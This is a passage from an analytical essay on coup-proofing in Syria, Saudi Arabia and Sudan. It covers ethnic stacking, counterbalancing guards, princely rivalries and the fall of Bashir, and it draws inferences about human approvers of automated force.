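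On the night of 26 February 1984, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in Damascus, and the next day they nearly fought the Defense Companies. Country Studies' *1982–1987 Political Developments*, a Library of Congress history, reports skirmishes that month and shots near the presidential palace. On 11 March Assad, now partly recovered, named three vice-presidents, including Rifaat. Heydar Aliyev, a member of the Soviet leadership, arrived the same day and stayed until the 13th. New Lines' *A Once Powerful Patriarch Returns to an Unrecognizable Syria* quotes Aliyev's recollection of talking to Assad for eight hours.

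Rifaat seems to have lost some of his own men at some point between 26 February and 30 March. Quinlivan relays a report that the sheikhs of the Murshidiyya ordered their followers to leave the Defense Companies, but does not give the date of the order or the number who obeyed. The Murshidiyya are an Alawite sect founded by Sulayman al-Murshid, who claimed in 1923 to be a prophet and whom the authorities executed about twenty years later. The Murshidi soldiers had leaders whom Rifaat had not appointed and who could withdraw them all at once. If the people who approve automated force are recruited from a close community, its leaders might one day withdraw them in the same way.

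Tlass later published a letter to the president from an unnamed Alawite group that had abandoned Rifaat. The group said its members had loved Rifaat only because they took him for his brother's right-hand man. Tlass was another of Rifaat's enemies, so the letter warrants the same caution as Khaddam's memories.

On the night of 30 March Rifaat ordered his forces into Damascus. His tanks took up positions at a central roundabout and on Mount Qasioun, above the city. Haydar sent anti-tank teams into the streets and put snipers near the homes of Rifaat's commanders. According to the Wikipedia article, Rifaat might have won if Haydar had joined him. Haydar is supposed to have said that he recognised no leader except Hafez and owed all his power and prestige to him.

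Hafez then went to see his brother. Seale's later biography of Hafez places the meeting at Rifaat's home, with their mother in the house. New Lines places it at Rifaat's headquarters, where Hafez arrived in uniform with his son Bassel. In both accounts, Hafez asked whether Rifaat wanted to bring down the regime and told him, "I am the regime." They argued, and Rifaat gave way.

Country Studies describes a second attempt in early May, after Assad had a relapse. Rifaat's men surrounded the broadcasting stations in Damascus and fought the Special Forces for a week in the coastal city of Latakia. Nine officers and about 200 soldiers died. Seale's report that July mentions only the standoffs of February and March, so the May attempt is less certain.

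On 28 May Assad put Rifaat on a plane to Moscow, together with Haydar, Fayyad and some 60 other officers and officials. The pretext was talks with the Soviet leaders. By July Rifaat was in Geneva, while Haydar and Fayyad were waiting in Bulgaria for permission to go home. Assad reduced the Defense Companies to an ordinary division, Unit 569, on regular army pay. Some of the men left out of the division, probably the Alawites he considered reliable, went to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard. Rifaat came back to Syria in November without his command, and later returned to exile in Europe.

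Both sides in this confrontation had Alawite commanders, and the rebel was the president's brother. Choosing commanders by sect and family had given Hafez no way to know in advance who would stand by him. Counterbalancing saved him. Rifaat had the largest force in the capital but could not win quickly while the others held out, and the delay gave Hafez time to recover, the Soviets time to intervene and the sheikhs time to call their men out. Hafez also sent away the two generals who had saved him, apparently because he thought that anyone who could stop a coup in Damascus could also start one.

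### Who deserted after 2011, and who stayed

Mass protests began in March 2011, Bashar al-Assad's forces fired on the demonstrators, and within a year Syria was in a civil war. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that desertion and casualties cut the armed forces from 295,000 in the spring of 2011 to 120,000 three years later. Up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted by July 2014, not counting recruits who never reported for duty. In July 2015 Bashar offered deserters an amnesty, apparently hoping to get some of them back.

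The Jerusalem Post's *Mentally battered Syrian soldiers abandon Assad* describes most early deserters as lower-ranking Sunnis, with some Druze following later. The officers above them were overwhelmingly Alawite, and the war increased the imbalance at the top. Al-Mustafa's *Brothers in Arms* (2020) reports that Alawites held all 40 of the highest posts in the armed forces, and that these officers came from a small part of the country.

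Good relations with the ruling family did not guarantee that a Sunni commander would stay. In July 2012, *Senior Sunni Defections in Syria* (Tabler and White 2012) discussed reports that Manaf Tlass, the son of Hafez's defence minister, had fled to Turkey. He was a brigadier general in the 105th Brigade of the Republican Guard, which had taken a large part in the repression and went on fighting for Bashar.

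The Carnegie Endowment interviewed about 90 former military personnel in 2014 and 2015 to find out why some soldiers deserted and others stayed. An article in Good Authority, which also draws on interviews with former soldiers, concludes that sectarianism was not a main driver of desertion. Almost all the respondents remembered good relations with comrades of every sect before the uprising. Mistrust grew once the fighting started, and Sunnis then felt constrained by the Alawites around them. Deserters may prefer to remember their decision as principled, and interviews with men who left are weak evidence about those who stayed. Still, the interviews suggest that the army of 2011 was not already divided into two hostile camps.

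Some Alawites defected too. Yaseen Sulayman ran an intelligence branch in the Latakia countryside, in the Alawite heartland. Judged by sect and occupation, he was among the men a ruler would most expect to stay loyal. He said in Syria Direct's *Alawite dissident warns* (2016) that he defected in June 2012 because he would not take part in killing Syrians, and then joined the rebels.

Many who wanted to leave could not. One navy sergeant in the Jerusalem Post's report spent six months in Saydnaya prison before he got away. According to The New Arab, commanders largely confined Sunni conscripts to their bases to prevent mass defections, and left most of the fighting to Iran-linked militias. These conscripts counted among the soldiers who stayed, even though the regime did not trust them to fight.

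Officers of any religion had more to lose by deserting. Kheder Khaddour's *Assad's Officer Ghetto* (2015) describes a military housing system that let officers buy homes around Damascus they could not otherwise have afforded. The largest complex, Dahiet al-Assad, lay north-east of the capital. Its residents lived among other officers' families and had little to do with the rest of Syrian society. An officer who deserted would lose his salary and probably the family home, and would have to get his wife and children out of a neighbourhood full of his colleagues.

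Pay, housing and surveillance could therefore keep both Sunni and Alawite officers from defecting. Sect probably mattered most because it shaped what each man expected after a rebel victory. A Sunni conscript could go home to his village or join the other side, while an Alawite officer had to consider whether the rebels would judge him by his sect, whatever he had done. No study has separated these motives well enough to show how much each contributed.

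Ethnic stacking affected how men left the army. Sunnis mostly deserted alone or in small groups, and few commanded a formation they could have taken with them. No armoured division changed sides and drove on Damascus. The army lost a great many men but kept its structure, which is roughly what a ruler who fears a coup would hope for.

It also left Bashar without enough soldiers he could trust. He expanded his guard well beyond its original recruits, as Saddam had done. The Middle East Institute (2018) traced five regiments, six brigades and 46 battalions of the Republican Guard through the Facebook pages of its commanders and fighters. Some were new brigades, and others were local militias or special forces units that the Guard had absorbed. Foreigners made up much of the remaining shortfall. New Lines' *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* lists militias from Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Pakistan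 and Afghanistan, and Russia sent its air force. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that the armed forces stopped working as one body and became a collection of units that relied on outsiders for money, patronage and support in battle.

### Eleven days in 2024

On 27 November 2024 Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that ruled the north-western province of Idlib, led an attack on government lines. Eleven days later Bashar fled to Moscow. On paper his army greatly outnumbered the rebels. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, written during the rebel advance, noted that the army had not carried out a real offensive since March 2020, and had fought that one alongside Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah.

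Aleppo, Syria's second city, fell on 29 November without a major fight. Two Syrian security sources quoted by Firstpost said the units there had received no clear plan, and that their superiors told them to work something out for themselves or fall back to Homs, more than 150 kilometres to the south. The regime did fight north of Hama, where it sent the elite, Russian-backed 25th Division. For *The Syrian army's collapse as told by the soldiers who fled*, Al-Aswad interviewed a 27-year-old conscript from that front who remembered constant gunfire and an officer ordering him to shoot. Hama fell on 5 December. Two days later the Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Iran Update December 7, 2024* (2024) that the army as a whole had probably collapsed. The Republican Guard and the 4th Armored Division, the successor to Rifaat's old force, made no serious stand in Damascus, and soldiers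 took off their uniforms and went home.

The simplest explanation is that there were few soldiers to begin with. Ynet's *Corruption and dependence on Iran and Hezbollah* describes Farhan al-Khuli, a poorly paid 23-year-old conscript at a post in Idlib. The post was supposed to have nine men, but six had bribed their way out, and one of the two who remained with him was mentally unfit to carry a weapon. If other posts were like this one, the army had far fewer soldiers than it did on paper.

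Foreign help had also gone. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, Iran was short of money, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah that autumn. The National's *How did the Syrian army collapse so rapidly* (2024) notes that all three were almost entirely absent, apart from a few Russian air strikes. Bashar did not appear in public to rally his troops, and his offer of a 50 per cent pay rise came far too late to have much effect.

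In *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, Belhadj Klaz (2024) blames the regime's collapse on the intelligence services, which he argues had disintegrated the army. This is the explanation closest to coup-proofing. It resembles Iraq in 2003, where commanders under constant watch could not prepare a defence together.

Ethnic stacking cannot explain why the regime fell when it did, because the officer corps was at least as Alawite in 2024 as in 2012, when it had survived far heavier losses. The loss of foreign support and years of miserable pay explain the timing better, since these conditions had changed since 2012. But stacking had helped make the regime dependent on foreigners. Bashar could conscript millions of Sunnis but would not trust them at the front, and after a decade of casualties he had too few Alawites to take their place.

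Stacking did achieve its narrower aim, since no general seized power. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, asked why Assad's forces had failed to act when those of Egypt, Libya, Algeria and Sudan had done so. In Egypt, Algeria and Sudan, the army itself had removed the president. Syria's commanders neither removed Bashar nor defended him. A ruler who needed only a few people to approve automated force would avoid part of this problem. He could pay a dozen approvers generously even when he could not feed an army, so they might never suffer the exhaustion that emptied Syria's front lines. This is an inference, and it assumes that his machines would keep working without foreign suppliers.

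### The killings of March 2025

Most Alawites did not fight hardest at the end, which is surprising if they fought for the Assads out of fear of revenge. The New Arab suggests this was partly because the rebels generally treated surrendering soldiers humanely. Quinlivan had recommended much the same approach for breaking a regime whose supporters expect to die with it.

The new government, under the Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham leader Ahmad al-Sharaa, dissolved the old army and began building a new one from the rebel factions. On 6 March 2025, armed Assad loyalists attacked government forces on the coast, where most Alawites live. Government troops and allied fighters then murdered Alawite civilians over several days. In August, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria reported that about 1,400 people had died, most of them civilians. It described fighters who asked people whether they were Alawite,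 separated the men from their families and shot them. It found no evidence that the government had planned or ordered the killings.

The fear of revenge that Batatu and the CIA had described four decades earlier was therefore well founded, even though the Assads had also encouraged it. But it was not enough to keep their army fighting. The most likely reason is that this fear makes a soldier fight only while he believes fighting can save the regime. Once the units on either side of him have fled, the same fear gives him a reason to get rid of his uniform before the rebels arrive.

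The massacres will probably make officers of other minority regimes more afraid to trust an enemy's promise of safety, so they may hold out longer. Someone who approves automated force might hold out longer still because, unlike a conscript near Hama who could see that his own rifle would make no difference, he may believe that the ruler's survival, and his own, depends on his consent.

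## Saudi Arabia: a tribal guard, and rule by many princes reduced to one

Hafez al-Assad nearly lost Syria to a brother he had put in command of the largest force in the capital. The Saudi royal family ran a similar risk for half a century. From the early 1960s, different princes commanded the army, the National Guard and the interior ministry's police, and each usually kept his force long enough to fill it with men who owed him their careers. No army coup succeeded, and none of these princes seized the throne for himself. In less than five months of 2017, King Salman and his son Mohammed removed the two princes whose forces they did not control.

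### The tribes that stayed loyal in 1929

The kingdom's founder, Abdulaziz, whom Western writers usually call Ibn Saud, began his conquest of Arabia by recapturing Riyadh, his family's old seat, with about sixty men. At first he relied on clansmen and on Bedouin who joined him for a raid and its loot, but they would not stay for a long war. *The Formative Moments That Shaped the Gulf Arab Militaries* (Barany, 2020) describes his solution. From 1913, missionaries and subsidies persuaded nomads to sell their animals and settle in colonies, where they farmed, prayed and prepared to fight. These men, the Ikhwan or "brethren", won every major battle for the next twelve years.

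After the conquests ended in 1925, Ibn Saud forbade raids across the new borders of Iraq, Kuwait and Jordan, which Britain guaranteed. The Ikhwan regarded the people there as infidels and fair targets. They also objected to his taxes, his telephone and his car, and to his failure to convert the Shiites of the east by force. When they declared a holy war on Iraq despite his explicit ban, he had to find out which tribes would fight for him. Quinlivan reports that he held a series of meetings through which he kept the support of many tribes and of the clergy of the strict Wahhabi school. In March 1929 he defeated the Ikhwan with townsmen, loyal tribesmen and help from British aircraft.

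Ibn Saud used the Ikhwan's faith to make them fight, and they rebelled because they kept to it after he compromised. A ruler who picks approvers of automated force for their devotion to a cause may run the same risk, since he could later want something the cause forbids.

Barany traces the Gulf monarchies' lasting distrust of their armies to this revolt. The new regular army took in units Ibn Saud had won by conquering the Hejaz, the region along the Red Sea, and it still recruited heavily there in 1999. The tribal fighters stayed separate. People called them the White Army because they wore traditional dress instead of uniforms. According to Quinlivan, this force became the National Guard and drew on the Howeitat, Manasir, al-Murrah, Ruwala and Anaza tribes, as well as the Shammar, a confederation based just north of the central region of Nejd. He says these tribes stood with Ibn Saud in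 1929. The royal family comes from the Anaza.

The Guard probably did not descend entirely from the loyal side. RANE's *Saudi Arabia a New National Guard for a New King* (2015) traces it to an Office of Jihad and Mujahideen that managed the Ikhwan and other tribal forces, so some of its early members may have been former rebels.

### Why the Guard had its own prince

A royal decree turned this office into the National Guard in 1954 and gave it its own budget, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *History of the Saudi National Guard* (2006). For the next eight years it was a small force with rifles and other light weapons. Country Studies' *The Reigns of Saud and Faisal* reports that King Saud, who succeeded his father in 1953, paid the tribes huge sums to accept his rule and supply recruits.

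Officers meanwhile overthrew the monarchies of Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and North Yemen in 1962. In October 1962 several Saudi air crews carrying supplies for the Yemeni royalists flew to Egypt instead. RANE reports that the royal family, no longer sure of its professional soldiers, decided to make the Guard as strong as the army. That year Prince Abdullah, one of Ibn Saud's sons, took command of the Guard. His mother came from the Shammar, one of the tribes that supplied its men. He kept the post for 48 years, the last five of them as king.

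The Guard might have to fight the army, so it could not safely take orders from the defence minister. A minister in charge of both could have ordered the Guard to stay in its barracks while the army moved on the palace, and plotters who captured his headquarters could have sent the same order in his name. He could also have kept the Guard short of money, which is presumably why it had a separate budget. Separate command also limited the minister's own power, which mattered because he was a prince and a possible king.

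### Garrisons between the army and the capital

After a defence survey in 1974, the government decided to station the regular army in expensive new military cities near trouble spots and invasion routes on the edges of the country. One of the army's main bases, at Tabuk in the north-west, is more than 1,000 kilometres from Riyadh.

A separate survey produced the plan for the Guard. Some of its units went to Hufuf, in the Eastern Province, to protect oil installations in an area with a large Shiite population. Most of the other large units went to tribal areas around the capital, with key garrisons at Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il. Quinlivan observes that the Guard's bases put it in a position to retake the cities Ibn Saud had once conquered.

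The army's position near the borders is weak evidence that the family feared a coup, because a government afraid only of foreign invasion would also have put it there. The Guard's position is better evidence, because its inland garrisons could do little against an invader at the frontier, but rebel troops marching on Riyadh would have had to get past them. Air force pilots faced a different restriction and often trained with too little fuel to fly far.

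By 1998 the regular army had nine brigades and the Guard had eight. Five of the Guard's brigades were infantry, with lighter weapons and less training than its mechanised units. Tribal leaders commanded the infantry, which Quinlivan thought brought these troops closer to the royal family. These leaders did not owe their standing to the Guard's commander, much like the sheikhs who called their followers out of Rifaat al-Assad's force in 1984.

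### How far the princes could check one another

The al-Saud were only about 0.2 per cent of the population, too few to fill an army, but they had more than enough princes to command several. Sultan, another of Ibn Saud's sons, ran the defence ministry from the early 1960s until he died in 2011. His brother Nayef ran the interior ministry from 1975 until he died in 2012. The interior ministry had the regular and secret police, a counterterrorist unit, the coast guard and a frontier force of more than 10,000 men. It also reportedly had a shadowy force, recruited from descendants of Ibn Saud's original fighters, that guarded banks and offices.

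The princes treated these posts almost as family property. Abdullah handed the Guard to his son Mutaib in 2010, and Nayef's son Muhammad took over the interior ministry in 2012, a few months after his father died. This matches Barany's description of Gulf armies, where a man is loyal first to whoever appointed him and has ties to the head of the royal family rather than to an institution.

The clearest case of princes restraining a king came early, in King Saud's years-long struggle with his half-brother Faisal, the crown prince. Saud reportedly threatened to turn the tribes loose on his opponents, which would have meant repeating his father's conquest. But Abdullah, who now commanded the tribal force that Saud had paid so much to build, sided with Faisal. By the usual account, the National Guard faced Saud's Royal Guard outside his palace in 1964, and Saud gave way without a battle. Senior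 princes and clerics replaced him with Faisal that November, and army officers had no part in the decision. ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, describes this as the end of years of palace intrigue, after which Saud went into exile.

Later kings let their relatives keep their forces. Fahd, who reigned from 1982 to 2005, never took the Guard from Abdullah, and Abdullah as king never took the defence ministry from Sultan. The forces probably helped to deter the kings, although custom and respect for age within the family may have had the same effect.

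There were fewer independent princes than the number of posts suggests, because Fahd, Sultan, Nayef and Salman, the present king, were full brothers. Abdullah was only their half-brother, so for most of this period the Guard was the one large force outside the full brothers' control.

The public gained little from this arrangement. In November 1979 the Guard killed about twenty people while putting down Shiite protests in the Eastern Province. No prince is known to have tried to stop the crackdown. The princes had reasons to prevent one another from taking over the state, but no comparable reason to refuse force against people outside the family.

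### The changes of 2017

Salman became king in January 2015 and made his son Mohammed defence minister. At the start of 2017 Mohammed was second in line to the throne. His older cousin Muhammad bin Nayef was crown prince and still ran the interior ministry, and Mutaib bin Abdullah headed the Guard.

On 21 June 2017 the king removed Muhammad bin Nayef from both his posts and made Mohammed bin Salman crown prince. In 2006 Abdullah had set up an Allegiance Council of senior princes to approve heirs, and officially 31 of its 34 members consented to the change. Press reports said that court officials had kept Muhammad bin Nayef in a palace overnight, without his telephones, until he agreed to go. Saudi officials denied this. If the reports are right, the court overcame a man with a large following by cutting him off from his supporters for one night. In any case, the forces he had led for almost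 five years did nothing to help him.

The king replaced Muhammad bin Nayef as interior minister with Muhammad's young nephew, Abdulaziz bin Saud bin Naif, keeping the post in the same branch of the family. A month later he took away much of the ministry's power. Decrees of 20 July created the Presidency of State Security, which the US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2017* calls an independent authority for domestic intelligence and counterterrorism. GDN Online's *Saudi King sets up State Security Presidency* reports that the new body received units including the domestic intelligence service, the special security and emergency forces, the security aviation units and the national information centre. The official explanation was that Muhammad's late father, Prince Nayef, had proposed the change.

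The new agency's head, General Abdulaziz al-Huwairini, was a career intelligence officer, not a prince. He reported to the prime minister, a post the king himself held, as MEED's *King Salman overhauls Saudi security apparatus* notes. The New Arab's *Saudi national security overhaul grants monarch sweeping new powers* predicted that the king and his son would handle the agency directly. The king also replaced the head of the Royal Guard the same day, according to ARY News' *Saudi Arabia sets up state security agency* (2017).

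That left Mutaib, whom the king dismissed from the National Guard on 4 November. That night the authorities arrested him and other princes, ministers and businessmen on accusations of corruption, and held most of them in a Riyadh hotel. They released Mutaib about three weeks later, after he reportedly agreed to pay more than a billion dollars. The Guard did not intervene, although his father and then he had led it for 55 years.

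The order of events helped the king. He removed the crown prince while Mutaib still commanded the Guard, then broke up the interior ministry's forces, and dismissed Mutaib when no other prince had a comparable force left. Mutaib might have done better to object to the crown prince's removal in June, but he would have taken a great risk for a cousin who was also a rival.

### Who holds the posts in 2026

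Mohammed bin Salman has been prime minister since 2022. In August 2026 King Salman renewed the cabinet under him and kept every minister in place, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). The Presidency of State Security was set up to answer to the prime minister, so it should now answer to Mohammed.

His brother Khalid is defence minister and attended his meeting with the American regional commander that November, according to Arab News' *Saudi crown prince receives commander of the US military in the region* (2026). Abdullah bin Bandar, a nephew of the king whose father commanded none of the main forces, became minister of the National Guard in December 2018. He and al-Huwairini appear to still be in office. The February royal orders reported in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia issues royal decree appointing new ministers, governors*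 (2026) moved several officials just below the interior minister but did not replace the heads of defence, the Guard or State Security.

Abdulaziz bin Saud bin Naif still runs the interior ministry. In October 2026 he opened a command centre for security drones in Riyadh, linked to 13 others around the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Interior Minister Reviews Facilities Security Forces Operations in Riyadh* (2026). These drones may need an operator for everything they do, in which case they are not automated force. But a minister who controls such a network may not need the loyalty of thousands of policemen across the country, which his great-uncles' generation depended on.

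These men would have less power left than their predecessors if they lost their posts, although most are also princes and a count of relatives would show little change since 2016. Abdullah had troops who had served him for decades, ties to their tribes and a son ready to succeed him, so a king who dismissed him had to consider how they would react. The present ministers got their posts from Salman or Mohammed, and Mohammed could probably replace any of them without worrying much about the others.

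The people who approve automated force could differ in the same way. An approver with his own following can refuse an order and expect somebody to object if the ruler dismisses him for it. If he owes his position only to the ruler, he can still refuse, but the ruler can replace him the same day. This is an inference from men who commanded troops. An approver without troops would need some other following, such as a party, a tribe or a branch of the ruling family.

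The events of 2017 also show that a following among the soldiers may do little to protect a prince. Perhaps Mutaib inherited his father's position but not his father's hold on the men. Barany's account suggests another explanation. If soldiers are loyal to whoever appoints them, and above him to the head of the royal family, a king who dismisses their commander can claim both loyalties. A following may therefore protect a prince much better against his cousins than against the king.

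### Restraint or paralysis

Some of the apparent restraint under the old system may have been an inability to act. Hertog (2011), in *Rentier militaries in the Gulf states*, argues that oil income let the Gulf's ruling families build security forces with several centres of power and enormous duplication. He thinks this made their rule more resilient, but it was a costly way to organise a military. Quinlivan noted that Saudi Arabia had expanded neither the army nor the Guard after the Gulf War, despite many proposals to do so. He could not tell whether the family feared a more widely recruited army or Saudis looked down on regular soldiering.

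The seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca in November 1979 supports this reading. Juhayman al-Otaybi, who led the militants, was a former member of the National Guard. The princes all wanted the mosque back, the senior clergy authorised force, and nobody held back on principle. The army, the Guard and the interior ministry's men still needed two weeks to retake it, and by most accounts they coordinated badly. Divided command was only part of the trouble, because the building was also hard to storm, with hostages inside and gunmen in the cellars.

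The princes were able to act together against a king in 1964, so paralysis does not explain that year. It better fits the decades afterwards, when no prince could reform another's force and few seem to have tried. Mohammed bin Salman's supporters can fairly say that he ended the paralysis. But the duplication that made the forces inefficient also meant that anyone who wanted to control all of them had to defeat or persuade several princes, and a ruler who ends the duplication also removes that obstacle.

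The war in Yemen fits neither reading well. Mohammed began an air campaign there in March 2015, two months after becoming defence minister and reportedly before Mutaib knew the full plan. The division of forces neither restrained nor paralysed him, because each prince could use his own force without the others' consent. Approval seats could work differently if a rule required several people to agree to the same order. Relatives with their own followings might then restrain a ruler more than the Saudi princes did, provided he could not replace them one at a time.

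## Sudan under Omar al-Bashir: the counterweight that turned on the ruler

The Saudi princes kept rival forces for half a century without sending them to war against each other. Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan from 1989 to 2019, built up a guard to protect himself from his army. In April 2019 the guard and the army removed him together, and four years later they began fighting each other in a civil war that continues.

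Bashir was an army officer who came to power in a coup on 30 June 1989. The National Islamic Front, an Islamist party, had planned the coup and recruited him to lead it after several other officers refused. *Sudan Uprising* (Young 2020) traces the party's distrust of the army to two earlier revolts. In 1964 some of the lower ranks joined the protesters and the regime quickly collapsed. In 1985, during the second revolt, the defence minister overthrew President Nimeiri, who was visiting Washington. The new rulers therefore gave the intelligence service a larger role and set up other forces alongside the army.

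### Stacking the leaders and stacking the ranks

Most research on ethnic stacking has looked at senior officers. *Unpacking Ethnic Stacking* (Allen 2019) argues that stacking includes several tactics, and that their effects depend on which ranks a ruler stacks. It compares three of Bashir's institutions: the regular army, the parallel Popular Defence Forces, and the ethnic militias. In the first two, Bashir stacked the leadership to guard against coups. The militias recruited whole units by tribe or ethnicity, and the government used them to wage war, mostly on civilians from other groups.

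Bashir executed 28 army officers in April 1990 after an alleged plot, and within five years he had forced as many as a third of the officers into retirement, targeting those with no ties to the party. He gave the top posts mainly to riverain Arabs, particularly men from three tribes along the Nile north of Khartoum that make up about 5 per cent of the population. Conscripts in the lower ranks came from the whole country. Several groups of officers still plotted against him, but Allen found that loyal officers stopped them when they had barely got beyond planning.

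The Popular Defence Forces, founded in November 1989 under a separate command, were Bashir's first large counterweight. By 1996 they had 150,000 members, against the army's 80,000. Hassan al-Turabi, the party's leader, and his followers had hoped the force would eventually replace the army, but the recruits had little training and died in large numbers fighting rebels in the south. A newspaper reported in 1997 that only 4,000 of the 70,000 young men due for training had joined. That year Bashir let the army take control of appointments in the force. In December 1999, when Turabi was about to have parliament curb the president's powers, Bashir surrounded the building with soldiers and tanks and dismissed him as speaker, and the Popular Defence Forces, despite their numbers, were too weak to affect the outcome.

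The militias grew out of the war in the south, when successive governments armed Arab herding peoples along the border. The Homr of South Kordofan, one of these peoples, had lived peacefully beside the Ngok Dinka, but their militias killed Dinka, stole their cattle and enslaved women and children. In April 2003 rebels in Darfur, in the west, raided an airbase, destroyed seven aircraft and killed more than seventy troops. So many of the army's soldiers came from Darfur that the government doubted they would fight there. It again armed Arab militias, which became known as the janjaweed, and as many as 300,000 people died in the following years from violence, hunger and disease.

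Allen thinks these units' rivalry with the people they attacked mattered more than whether they shared the ruler's ethnicity. The government even paid Nuer and Shilluk fighters, who were not Arabs, to fight other southerners. The militias also helped Bashir stay in power, although he had not created them for this purpose, because communities fighting one another could not unite against Khartoum.

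According to Allen, army helicopters and aircraft joined the attacks on villages in Darfur, which they could do only with authorisation from the chief of staff's office in Khartoum. A human had to approve their use, but that approval came from the part of the army that Bashir had stacked most heavily, and the requirement did not protect the villagers.

Allen chose Sudan because stacking there was extreme. An extreme case is useful for developing an idea but is a weak test of it. He worked mainly from other scholars' books, and no exact figures exist for the ethnic origins of army officers. His figures for northerners in government, such as 80 per cent of the top palace staff, come from the *Black Book*, which a Darfur rebel movement published to expose northern dominance. He also infers the purpose of each tactic largely from how the regime used the force involved. *Unpacking "Stacking"*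 (Allen and Brooks, 2023) later proposes extensions to this research, with examples from other regimes in Africa and the Middle East.

The 2019 study does not cover the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which complicate its distinction. They began as the kind of militia Allen describes as an instrument of war, but Bashir later relied on them to protect him from a coup.

### From the janjaweed to a presidential guard

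The militia leaders of Darfur expected posts and payments, and when these fell short they fought each other and sometimes the government. According to *The Republic of Kadamol* (Craze and Makawi, 2025), a study for the Small Arms Survey, Bashir could not control the militias and also feared a coup by his own high command. He used the RSF to address both problems. It brought former janjaweed into a formal force under the intelligence service, outside the army's command. The RSF took this form in 2013, although International Crisis Group's *Safeguarding Sudan's Revolution* (2019) dates its beginnings to 2011.

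Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was the operations commander of the Rapid Support Forces and soon became their real leader. He came from a family of camel-herding Arabs who had moved from Chad. He left primary school early and did well as a trader before he joined the janjaweed. His men fought rebels and burned villages in Darfur, but Bashir also used them in the capital, where they helped suppress protests in 2013.

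Bashir gradually gave up the pretence that the militias acted on their own. Small Arms Survey's *Remote-control breakdown* (2017) explains that the government had valued militias partly because it could deny responsibility for their actions. But leaders such as Musa Hilal, the best-known janjaweed commander, said openly that they followed government orders, and demanded official status. In May 2014 the authorities arrested a leading opposition politician, Sadiq al-Mahdi, after he criticised abuses by the RSF.

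In early 2017 parliament passed a law that put the RSF directly under the president. Bashir took to calling its commander, Hemedti, "Hemayti", which means "my protection". Military sources cited by ThePrint said the army's leaders had long worried about the force and did not want it in their ranks. Sudanese intelligence officers told Craze and Makawi that the regime began to lose control of the RSF with the 2017 law, which removed the force from their supervision. That November Hemedti defeated Hilal, whom Bashir considered disloyal, and the authorities imprisoned Hilal. This left Bashir without the one militia leader who might have balanced Hemedti in Darfur.

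Bashir expected the RSF to fight rebels in the provinces, put down protests in Khartoum and deter his generals. He may have thought Hemedti, its commander, was a safe choice because Hemedti could not easily replace him. Hafez al-Assad's brother could present himself as an heir, but Khartoum's officers and politicians regarded Hemedti as an uneducated provincial, and some called him a foreigner. If Bashir reasoned this way, he overlooked the possibility that Hemedti could help someone else take power and then share it.

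### A second paymaster

In 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted troops for their war in Yemen, and Bashir needed money. He sent roughly 10,000 RSF men and some regular soldiers. Craze and Makawi report that an RSF fighter earned $22,000 for six months and about $10,000 more when he came home. International Crisis Group puts the pay for an offensive deployment at up to $10,000, but adds that some recruits paid bribes to go. The regulars mostly guarded the Saudi border while the RSF fought at the front. The RSF men returned with combat experience and Saudi weapons. Estimates of the RSF's size by 2019 range from 30,000 to 50,000 men.

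Yemen also gave Hemedti his own connections in the Gulf. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who commanded the army's contingent in Yemen, made similar connections. According to Craze and Makawi, each man presented himself to the Emiratis as the future ruler of a Sudan without Islamists.

Analysts dispute how much gold added to this. Hemedti took over mines at Jebel Amer in Darfur after defeating Hilal, and International Crisis Group counts his gold wealth among the main sources of his power. Craze and Makawi think the importance of gold is exaggerated. They doubt a UN estimate that the mines had brought Arab militias $123 million a year, and point out that the army's businesses earned far more. They argue that the gold money went to the Dagalo family, while nearly all of the RSF's budget came from mercenary work and the Sudanese state.

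If they are right, Hemedti no longer depended solely on Khartoum in 2018. Bashir's money gave him less control over the RSF, because its fighters could expect foreign governments to keep paying them after he lost power, and those governments were losing patience with him.

### April 2019

Protests over the tripling of bread prices began in December 2018 and soon turned into demands for Bashir to go. On 22 February 2019 he declared a state of emergency and formed a security committee of men he believed loyal. It included senior army officers, Hemedti, a police representative and the intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, whom he had once jailed on suspicion of plotting. The committee resembled an approval body packed by the ruler, because Bashir had picked its members during a crisis and needed their cooperation to use force on a large scale.

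On 6 April protesters marched to army headquarters in Khartoum and began a sit-in outside. Riot police and intelligence personnel were ready to block the protesters, but a source told International Crisis Group that forces led by Gosh held them back. Over the next days intelligence units, police and auxiliaries attacked the sit-in with live ammunition and tear gas. Witnesses quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* said army personnel tried to protect the protesters and guarded the entrance to the site. At dawn on 9 April a third attempt to clear the sit-in failed, and Dabanga, a Sudanese news service, reported that several soldiers were wounded defending the crowd.

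The air force chief, Salah Abdelkhalig, gave his version soon afterwards in SBS's *The son protested the dictator. The father helped throw him out*. Bashir had promoted him in February to strengthen his own position. Once the shooting started, some of Abdelkhalig's men left their posts to defend the protesters, and there were gun battles outside the gates. His son, an airline pilot, messaged him to say he was in the crowd. Abdelkhalig told the protesters the army would not fight them.

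Bashir's order to the committee is known only second-hand. In Dabanga's *El Tayyar editor* (2019), the newspaper editor Osman Mirghani recounts what the generals told him after the coup. They said that on the day before they decided to act, Bashir gave them 48 hours to remove everyone from the site and cited a religious doctrine that allowed a leader to kill 30 per cent of his people, or even half. The generals had an interest in making the order sound monstrous. But CMI, a Norwegian research institute, also reports that about a week before his fall, Bashir apparently told the security forces to crush the protests, whatever it took.

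The army's commanders did not carry out the order. Gosh had already let the crowd gather. Hemedti turned against Bashir in the first week of April, which International Crisis Group regards as the turning point. The units still attacking the sit-in had failed to get past ordinary soldiers. Only the RSF was strong enough to clear the site against the army's wishes, so Bashir could not clear it without Hemedti.

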